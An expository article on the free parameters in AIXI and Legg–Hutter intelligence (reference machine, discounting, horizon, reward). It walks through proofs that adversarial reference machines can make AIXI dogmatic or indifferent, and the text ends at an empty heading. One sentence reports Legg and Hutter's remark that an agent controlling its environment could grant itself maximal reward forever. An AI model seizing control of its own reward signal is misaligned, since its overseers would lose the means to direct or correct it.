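# Free parameters in formal definitions of intelligence: reference machine, discounting, horizon and reward

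## What do formal definitions of intelligence leave open?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of ideal agents, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began to publish in 2000. Its central agent, AIXI, maximises expected reward while knowing in advance only that its environment follows some computable rule. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the theory to define a measure called Legg–Hutter intelligence. It scores every possible agent by the reward the agent can expect on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can run AIXI or calculate this score exactly, so both serve only as ideals.

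Each definition fits on one line but contains free parameters, which are parts that the definition leaves open and that someone must fix before it yields an answer. Locating them requires building the two formulas from their pieces.

### Agents, environments and value

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence, distilled from those psychologists had given, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns exchanging signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. Legg and Hutter added it because they could not assume that an agent understands language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a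 trick that can't be explained to it. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is therefore always to get more reward, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

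The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and in this theory an agent is its policy. The agent's internal workings don't affect its score, and Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table would count as intelligent if it did well enough in enough environments.

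The value of a policy in an environment is its expected reward there. Consider a game in which a policy guesses how many heads two coins will show and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average and "always guess 2" earns 25. If each coin lands heads four times out of five, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so "always guess 2" earns more. A policy that counts heads and switches its guess when the coins look biased will do well in both versions of the game. A measure of general intelligence should pick out roughly this quality, which shows only when one averages over several environments.

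Rewards also arrive over time, and a total needs a rule for adding them up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per cycle with an agent that spends 80 cycles exploring, at 0.2 on average, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 cycles they are about 900 and 936. So the ranking depends on when one stops counting, or on how much the later cycles weigh. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep the rule general. A discount function gives each time step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$, and the weights must have a finite sum $\Gamma$. For an environment that always returns a next percept, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then

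$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that may happen when $\pi$ meets $\mu$. Dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when each reward lies in that range. If the weights are all zero after some step $m$, then $m$ is the agent's lifetime, and nothing that happens later makes any difference to its choices.

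### Why simplicity needs a machine

There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average over them cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong.

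To turn the principle into arithmetic one needs a measure of simplicity, and the theory takes it from computing. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, given a suitable program. An interpreter for any ordinary programming language would be one, if its memory never ran out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a chosen universal machine $U$ print $x$:

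$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a machine $U$, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of its number in a fixed list of all environments.

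An environment $\mu$ then gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about a millionth. The weight is the probability of producing the shortest program for $\mu$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The theory uses machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

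These weights are one example of a universal prior. In Leike and Hutter's definition, a universal prior assigns a positive weight to every environment in the class, with the weights summing to at most 1. Because every weight is positive, the agent never rules out a computable environment before seeing any evidence. The average of all the environments, weighted by such a prior, is called a universal mixture, usually written $\xi$, and it behaves like a single environment.

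### The two formulas

Legg–Hutter intelligence puts these pieces together:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The class of environments $E$ represents the "wide range" in the informal definition, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, the policy's value in each environment, represents the ability to achieve goals. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ applies Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. A chess computer such as Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among many simpler ones in which Deep Blue can do nothing useful. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, also gave the formula as $\Upsilon(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, which defines an agent's intelligence as its value in the universal mixture $\xi$.

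AIXI is the agent that does best in that mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote its choice of action in cycle $k$ as

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The AIXI formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program is a candidate environment and contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so short programs dominate the sum. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history so far. Random environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

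The square bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle $k$ to the end of the lifetime $m$. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each sum averages over what the environment may return, and each maximum picks the best action given what the environment has already returned. The two must alternate because a later action can depend on an earlier percept, as a chess player's reply depends on the opponent's move. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action to take now.

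No policy has a higher $\Upsilon$ than AIXI, provided that both formulas use the same prior and count rewards in the same way. This result follows from how $\Upsilon$ was constructed. Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had designed to match the AIXI equation. If someone changes the prior or the way rewards are counted in $\Upsilon$ without making the same change to AIXI, AIXI is no longer guaranteed to score highest.

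### Where somebody has to choose

The reference machine $U$ appears explicitly in the AIXI formula and implicitly in $\Upsilon$, through $K$. Neither formula specifies which of the infinitely many universal machines to use. In 2006 Legg and Hutter addressed the choice briefly: "we simply pick one universal Turing machine U and fix it". The choice of machine leaves considerable freedom in how environments are weighted. Given any universal machine, we can build a second one that outputs the description of the Two Coins Game when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise strips off a leading 1 and behaves like the first machine. The second machine is also universal, and on it the Two Coins Game has a weight of one half.

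The bracket $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ also involves a choice of discount function and horizon. It weights all rewards up to $m$ equally, though other discount functions are possible, and the value of $m$ is not specified. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considered several horizons, including a fixed lifetime, one that grows with the agent's age, and an infinite one. He could not say whether the choice would be marginal or become a central topic for the theory.

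The range of the reward is partly a technical matter, since a bound of some kind keeps the sums finite, but neither formula determines what makes $r_t$ large or small. For a robot with an AIXI brain, Hutter suggested in 2012 combining the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with marks from a teacher. Legg and Hutter noted that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that an agent with full control over the environment could give itself the maximum reward forever. They thought a separate goal system between agent and environment would be more accurate, but made it part of the environment for convenience. The sum in $\Upsilon$ includes every computable reward rule that respects the bound, so nobody has to select one. But it weights the rules by the length of their programs on $U$, so the choice of what to reward becomes a choice of reference machine.

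The smaller choices are the sets of possible actions and percepts, the class of environments, and how AIXI chooses between equally good actions. These choices differ across three of the theory's main papers.

| Choice | Hutter, 2003 | Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Leike and Hutter, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference machine | any universal machine | any universal machine | any universal machine |
| Weight of later rewards | equal up to a horizon, then zero | equal, with total reward at most 1 | any non-negative weights with a finite sum |
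| Range of a single reward | 0 to some fixed maximum | rational numbers from 0 to 1 | real numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Class of environments | programs on the reference machine | computable probability measures | a wider class, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 |
| Ties between actions | first in dictionary order, as a suggestion | irrelevant to the score | arbitrary |

### A single definition?

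Geometric discounting, the usual way to weight later rewards, shrinks each reward by a constant factor per time step, which someone has to choose. In 2007 Legg and Hutter objected to this because they required "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions" that varied with a free parameter. They instead admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which makes a discount function unnecessary.

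By that standard, the reference machine should have troubled them just as much, since every choice of $U$ produces a different $\Upsilon$. In defence they cited the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a constant number of bits, and so every weight by at most a constant factor. This limits how much the weights can change, but it doesn't preserve the ranking of policies. Suppose policy A earns full reward in environment X and nothing in environment Y, policy B does the reverse, and the two score equally everywhere else. If the shortest programs for X and Y are 10 and 12 bits long, A gets 1/1,024 from these two environments and B gets 1/4,096. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, B leads by the same margin, although each weight has changed only by a factor of four.

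Legg and Hutter list "Unbiased" among their measure's good properties. Under that heading, they note that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on how its designers weight different kinds of problem, and so on the designers' culture and values. Universal computation was meant to remove that dependence, but they concede that it does not do so entirely, because "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". Yet the same list describes the measure as objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

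The two entries can be partly reconciled. Elsewhere in the paper, "objective" means free of subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges, on which the Turing test relies. Once someone has chosen $U$, the value of $\Upsilon$ for a given policy is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the definition doesn't specify $U$, so the paper establishes only that the measure is objective relative to a choice of $U$.

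They also expected the problem to be small in practice. They thought that switching from one simple reference machine to another would make little difference for highly capable agents, and natural choices of machine did not seem to have much effect on the ranking of the simple agents they had considered. The 2006 paper had listed dependence on the reference machine among the measure's weaknesses and said that it could be significant for agents less complex than the machine. They proved none of these claims. Eight years after the longer paper, Leike and Hutter proved that an unfortunate reference machine can make AIXI stick to almost any policy, and called AIXI a "relative theory".

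Hutter's account of where the arbitrariness lies changed between 2003 and 2012. In 2003 he presented AIXI as "parameter-free", noted that it "(slightly) depends" on the universal machine, and called the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. In 2012 he described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. Yet the same article lets the reader choose any finite sets of actions and percepts, any large finite lifetime and "any reasonable U". Much depends on what counts as "reasonable", because the universal machine $U$ determines the prior, and leaving $U$ open therefore leaves the prior open too.

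The most recent statement is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. It lists three core assumptions of AIXI: the environment is computable, prior probabilities follow the universal prior, and somebody has specified a time horizon or a discounting scheme. For tasks without a fixed length, the report says, the trade-off between early and late rewards "has no unique optimal solution", so one has to choose. It considers the prior "not an arbitrary choice", because it follows from first principles in the mathematics of information. Those principles may well justify a preference for short programs, but they do not determine which machine to measure their length on, and the report acknowledges among the theory's shortcomings that this may matter in practice. The choice matters less for the report's own purposes, since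 it uses the Legg–Hutter score only to give some grounding to informal notions of human-level and superhuman intelligence, and says that the score is not meant literally.

A free parameter can be harmless. AIXI's expected reward in the mixture is the same however it breaks ties, and Hutter expected the sets of actions and percepts to introduce no bias as long as they were simple enough. The choice of reference machine, discount function, lifetime or reward matters if a different setting would change what the agent does or how two agents rank, and how much it matters depends on how large that change can be.

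## How can a choice of reference machine make an agent dogmatic?

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to matter little, mainly because of the invariance theorem. The theorem roughly supports that expectation for a program that only predicts, but not for an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct a reference machine that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy, however foolish, as long as the policy's expected future reward doesn't fall too low.

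### Why a predictor is safe

Let $U$ and $U'$ be two universal machines. Since $U'$ can imitate every machine, some program makes it imitate $U$. Such a program is a compiler. If it is $c$ bits long, then putting it in front of any program for $U$ gives a program that has the same output on $U'$. So for every string $x$,

$$K_{U'}(x) \leq K_U(x) + c.$$

Swapping the two machines gives the same inequality with a different constant. This result is the invariance theorem, and it is strong because $c$ depends only on the machines, not on $x$.

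Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a prediction method that AIXI extends to action. Like AIXI, it weights programs by their length, but it only reads a sequence of bits and guesses each next bit, always choosing the one with the higher probability in the mixture. Suppose a computable rule generates the sequence $x$, and the shortest program for $x$ is $K(x)$ bits long. This program never contradicts the data, so the mixture always gives the bits seen so far a probability of at least the program's weight, $2^{-K(x)}$. Each wrong guess at least halves that probability, because the mixture gave the actual next bit a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore makes at most $K(x)$ errors, even on an infinite sequence. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same bound.

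By the invariance theorem, changing the machine raises this bound by at most $c$. If the rule has a 20-bit program on $U$ and the compiler takes 1,000 bits, a predictor based on $U'$ makes at most 1,020 errors in total. But if the shortest program is longer than the stretch of sequence one cares about, the bound gives no guarantee for that stretch, as Leike and Hutter point out. On an endless sequence, the machine's bias eventually wears off.

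### What an agent never finds out

The argument works because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it learns as much from a wrong guess as from a right one. An agent's percepts, however, depend on what it does. Somebody who orders the same dish every evening learns how good that dish is but gets no evidence about the rest of the menu. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, traced the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference between an active agent and a passive predictor.

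AIXI still has one guarantee, which is on-policy learning. As it follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. It has no such guarantee for other policies, some of which may be far better.

Leike and Hutter use "heaven" for an environment that gives reward 1 forever and "hell" for one that gives reward 0 forever. In one possible environment, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to heaven and taking $\beta$ first leads to hell, while in another the reverse is true. Whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that an agent do well from the start in every computable environment.

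Asymptotic optimality is a more modest demand. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value converges to the best value attainable from its current situation, in every environment of the class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to do this on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both versions are lenient in that an agent that falls into hell counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

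Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, and nor is any other Bayesian agent with a static prior, meaning one that is fixed at the start and updated only by Bayes' rule. He developed this further in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle the trade-off between exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

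Leike gives a short version of the proof. In an environment $\mu$, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or it can explore. If it explores at step $t$, it enters a corridor that gives no reward and is so long that at most a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight lies beyond the end. The value of exploring is therefore at most $1/t$.

If the agent explored infinitely often, on-policy learning would drive its estimate of how well it will do at those moments towards zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and is the true environment, so its weight never drops below its prior weight $w(\mu)$, and in $\mu$ the agent could always earn 1/2 by staying. The agent's estimate of the best it can do is therefore never below $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent must stop exploring at some step $t_0$. In a second environment that matches $\mu$ until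 $t_0$ and makes exploration worthwhile afterwards, the agent sees no difference, keeps collecting its 1/2, and from then on falls short of the optimum by another 1/2.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe a similar result from a simulation in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They put a scaled-down Bayesian agent into a maze of 20 by 20 tiles with more than one source of reward. The agent explored much of the maze, found a mediocre source in the lower part and settled there without discovering the better one in the upper centre. The agent planned only a few steps ahead, which may partly explain this.

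Orseau's theorem holds for every static prior, so no choice of reference machine can make AIXI asymptotically optimal. But the machine influences when the agent stops exploring and which policy it has settled on by then. In the worst case, the agent never explores, and the choice of machine determines its policy.

### The dogmatic prior

Let $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ be the expected future value of a policy $\pi$ in a universal mixture $\xi$ after the history $h$, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one whenever the agent has always acted as $\pi$ would and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

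The proof begins with a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ returns percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. Once the agent takes an action that $\pi$ would not have taken, $\nu$ returns reward 0 at that step and every later one. The policy $\pi$ has to be computable because a program that implements $\nu$ must compute what $\pi$ would do. The paper's class of environments contains $\xi$, so it also contains $\nu$.

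The new mixture combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight it had in $\xi$. All weights are positive and add up to no more than 1, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture, and an agent that maximises expected reward in it is an AIXI.

Next comes the effect of experience. Let $h$ be any history in which the agent has conformed to $\pi$. Since $\nu$ copies $\xi$ on such histories, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives $\nu$ the weight

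$$w_{\nu}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The remaining weight, $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, is on $\xi$. The history has cancelled out, so these weights don't change with the number of steps. For a predictor, a constant factor in the prior does no lasting harm if the competing hypotheses eventually predict different percepts, because the evidence then outweighs it. But the agent's two hypotheses predict the same percepts for as long as it conforms, so the factor never shrinks.

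It remains to compare values. If the agent goes on conforming, $\nu$ and $\xi$ promise the same, so conforming is worth $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, which is more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. If it deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

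Conforming is strictly better, which completes the proof.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are 10/11 for the punishing environment and 1/11 for the ordinary mixture. Deviating is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if $\xi$ makes it almost certain that some other policy would earn the maximum from now on. An agent whose current policy is worth 0.11 therefore keeps it and forgoes nearly 0.9.

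The Two Coins Game shows that an agent can stay dogmatic even after it learns how the coins behave. Let the coins be fair and let $\pi$ be "always guess 2", which earns an average of 25 cents a round, while "always guess 1" would earn 50. Give the agent the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and suppose that $\pi$'s expected value in $\xi$ stays above 0.1 while the agent is learning. The agent sees how the coins land in every round, so it eventually predicts correctly that one head will come up half the time. It still always guesses 2 because, after allowing for the likely punishment, it values guessing 1 at only about 1/11 of 50 cents. If it guessed differently, the first nonzero reward after that would refute $\nu$ and leave the agent with the ordinary mixture $\xi$.

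Leike and Hutter chose the name "dogmatic" because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. Given its prior, an agent that believes in hell with probability 10/11 is right to be careful, and AIXI makes no mistake in reasoning anywhere in the proof. The problem comes entirely from that probability, which the definition leaves open.

### How firm is the grip?

The condition that $\pi$'s expected value stays above $\varepsilon$ suggests that one could in principle end the agent's dogmatism by withholding reward. If conforming to $\pi$ goes badly enough, the agent has little to lose and may try something else. In the Two Coins Game, a guess of 1 could look better only if conforming were worth less than about 4.5 cents a round.

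But whoever chooses the machine can keep the agent from abandoning $\pi$ for as long as they like. There are only finitely many possible histories up to any step $k$, and after each of them $\pi$ still has some positive expected value in $\xi$, since $\xi$ always includes environments that will reward it later. If the dogmatic prior is built with an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values, the agent copies $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps whatever happens. Discounting leaves little weight on rewards after a sufficiently distant $k$, so Leike and Hutter conclude that for every computable policy there is an AIXI whose value is as close as one likes to that policy's in every environment, computable or not. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable, because a finite table can hold all its actions, and the agent then copies it exactly until the end.

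A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at easy tasks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and a policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, well above a small $\varepsilon$, so a suitable reference machine makes AIXI follow this policy and do worse than guessing by coin toss. According to Leike and Hutter, an AIXI that looks only one step ahead does succeed at this task. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI keep pulling one lever of a slot machine, or keep repeating a loop of moves, provided that doing so yields some reward.

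Ordinary Bayesian agents can become dogmatic too, not just AIXI. Leike proved the theorem a second time without assuming that the mixture is itself one of the environments. He gave every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and punishes it forever if it deviates, and he moved a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin. This weighting can make an agent dogmatic even if it considers a much smaller set of environments than AIXI does, as long as the set includes the twins.

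The main exception is an agent that considers only environments without hell. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can always return to any state it has left. If the agent considers only finite environments of this kind, and its effective horizon (how far ahead rewards still make a noticeable difference to it) keeps growing, its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. Leike adds that the growing horizon is essential. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent stuck with one policy, presumably because a long enough period without reward is then as bad for the agent as hell.

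### A simulated dogmatist

One simulation of a dogmatic prior exists, in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis that Leike and Hutter supervised. The thesis presents a program that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Its standard test is a 10-by-10 maze of tiles in which the agent starts in a corner. One tile gives a reward of 100 three times out of four, and every step elsewhere gives a reward of −1. The agent plans six steps ahead, and a run lasts 200 steps.

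To make the agent dogmatic, Aslanides gave it a prior that assigned a high probability, but less than 1, to the adjacent tiles being traps. Falling into a trap would give a reward of −5 per step forever, whereas waiting in the corner gave −1 per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and collected no positive reward.

The run confirms the mechanism in a setting where one can watch it. Aslanides wrote the beliefs about traps into the prior by hand, without using a reference machine, so the run doesn't test the theorem. It also doesn't show how often such priors might arise by accident. The published 2017 paper omits this case, and all its agents start from a uniform prior.

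### A machine that makes every policy optimal

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, produces an agent with no preferences at all. It applies to an AIXI with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. The new machine $U'$ treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key $s$ and the rest as a program $p$ for the old machine $U$. It then runs $p$, but not on the agent's real actions:

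$$U'(s\,p,\; a) = U(p,\; a \;\mathrm{xor}\; s).$$

Xor compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Wherever the key has a 1, the environment receives the opposite of the bit the agent output.

For a lifetime of two steps, the four possible keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent's actions are 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, depending on the key. If the agent's actions are 1 and then 1, it receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. These are the same four sequences in a different order, and all the keys have the same weight because they have the same length. The average reward over the keys is therefore the same for every sequence of actions. Since this holds for every program $p$, it holds for the whole mixture, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does.

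Experience doesn't help the agent choose its next action, because each step has its own key bit, independent of the others. A one-time pad is unbreakable for the same reason. An agent that sees a high reward after doing 0 may learn something about $p$ and the key bit it just used, but nothing about the next one. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Under the rule Hutter suggested in 2003, it would take the first action in dictionary order at every step.

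For three or more actions, a cyclic shift replaces xor. The assumption of a finite lifetime is harder to drop. The key has to cover the whole lifetime, so extending the lifetime without changing the machine makes the agent's actions matter again after step $m$, and the theorem fails.

### How strange are these machines?

To measure how far the bad machines are from a good one, $U$, Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers between them. Leike's thesis adds a third case, the Gödel prior. In the table, $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ imitate itself, and the constants are small fixed additions to the compiler length.

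| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |
| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\text{Peano arithmetic})$ + constant | 0 |

The middle column measures how hard it is to describe the bad machine using the good one. For the dogmatic prior, a compiler has to contain $U$, the policy and the threshold, so a complicated policy makes the machine complicated too. But "do nothing" is a very short policy, so the description of a machine that is dogmatic about it is only a little longer than that of $U$ itself.

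The last column shows how much longer an ordinary program is on the bad machine. For the indifference prior, it is one bit longer for each step of the agent's life. If the agent lives for a million steps, no program on that machine is shorter than a million bits, which is why Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural.

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs a 4-bit prefix on ordinary programs. This reduces their weight to 1/16 of what it was, and the punishing environment can have the other 15/16, so deviating is worth at most 1/16. (The weights 1/2 and $\varepsilon/2$ from the proof above would require 5 bits because they leave some of the available weight unused.) Even a threshold of one in a million requires only 20 bits.

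These numbers are very small by the standards of the invariance theorem. A predictor that switches from $U$ to the machine with the 4-bit compiler makes at most 4 additional errors over an infinite sequence, but an agent that makes the same switch may never take an action of its own choosing. Because a bad machine can do this much damage, Leike and Hutter concluded that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

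The Gödel prior has a compiler of length 0, since its machine gives the same output as $U$ on every program. It affects AIXI$tl$, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only policies whose value estimates it can prove are not too high. Leike's machine first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value estimate. This never happens if arithmetic is consistent, but AIXI$tl$ would have to prove that it never happens to verify any policy on this machine. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem, so AIXI$tl$ has no verified policies to choose from.

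Leike and Hutter say that all the machines in their paper "should be considered unnatural", and their abstract speaks of "unlucky or adversarial choices". These descriptions seem fair. Their theorems establish that bad machines exist but don't estimate how common they are, so they don't show that AIXI would behave dogmatically with an everyday programming language as its reference machine. But so far "unnatural" is only a judgment about particular examples. The definition of AIXI allows the dogmatic machine just as it allows any other, and a rule that allowed only machines with short compilers to and from $U$ could still let it in. Such a rule would also leave open which machine $U$ should be.

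## Can any agent be ranked most intelligent?

An agent's Legg–Hutter score is its value in the universal mixture, so the ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine. The constructions that make AIXI misbehave can therefore distort the measure too. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that AIXI scores close to zero on some machine.

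On any one scale, the AIXI that uses the same mixture scores highest. The agent that minimises expected reward under that mixture, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", scores lowest. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns one task into the other. No policy reaches 0 or 1, because the mixture includes both a heaven, where every policy gets the maximum reward, and a hell, where every policy gets none.

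### A score that depends on one action

Let $\nu$ be an environment in which the first action settles everything: $\alpha$ leads to heaven and $\beta$ leads to hell. Leike and Hutter mix it with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi.$$

Like the dogmatic mixture, $\xi'$ is still universal. Every policy scores either above 0.999, if it starts with $\alpha$, or below 0.001, if it starts with $\beta$. An agent's actions after the first step can change its score by at most 0.001. If $\alpha$ is "do nothing", an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999.

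The same trick works against AIXI. We can choose $\xi'$ so that the first action of the AIXI that uses $\xi$ leads to hell. On the new scale, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. This doesn't contradict the theorem that AIXI has the highest score, because an AIXI that used $\xi'$ would take a different first action too.

One can also keep the intelligence measure fixed and change AIXI's prior. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum, since a finite table can copy enough of the lowest-scoring agent's early actions to nearly match its score. An AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about that policy will follow it, and so will also score close to the minimum.

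If the scale uses a dogmatic prior instead, the favoured policy scores close to the best agent on that scale, because the two behave almost identically. Leike and Hutter's example is again "do nothing". The policy's score need not be close to 1, because if idleness earns little in $\xi$, even the best score on the dogmatic scale is low. The heaven-and-hell mixture gives the idle agent a higher score.

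*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarizes these results as "any policy can be optimal on some machine", though this is strictly true only for agents with a finite lifetime. The paper concludes that if some classes of machines are good for induction, those classes can't allow arbitrary weights.

### Doing without weights

Pareto optimality avoids the problem with the prior weights because it compares agents without averaging over environments, but it cannot identify a most intelligent agent. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this definition, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy does too.

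Suppose some rival did at least as well as policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a history that both policies can reach and after which they act differently, with some reward still to come. Some environment plays out the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption.

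Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because they defend $\pi$ against its challengers. A buddy environment is always computable, even if $\pi$ isn't, since its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, "always guess 1" earns twice as much reward as "always guess 2". But "always guess 2" has a "buddy" environment, which gives reward forever if the first guess is 2 and never otherwise, so it is Pareto optimal. The same is true of every other policy, since each has its own buddy. Calling "always guess 2" the worse policy requires giving its buddy environment less weight than the game with fair coins. Shrinking the class of environments somewhat doesn't help, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many states.

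### One environment, or all of them equally

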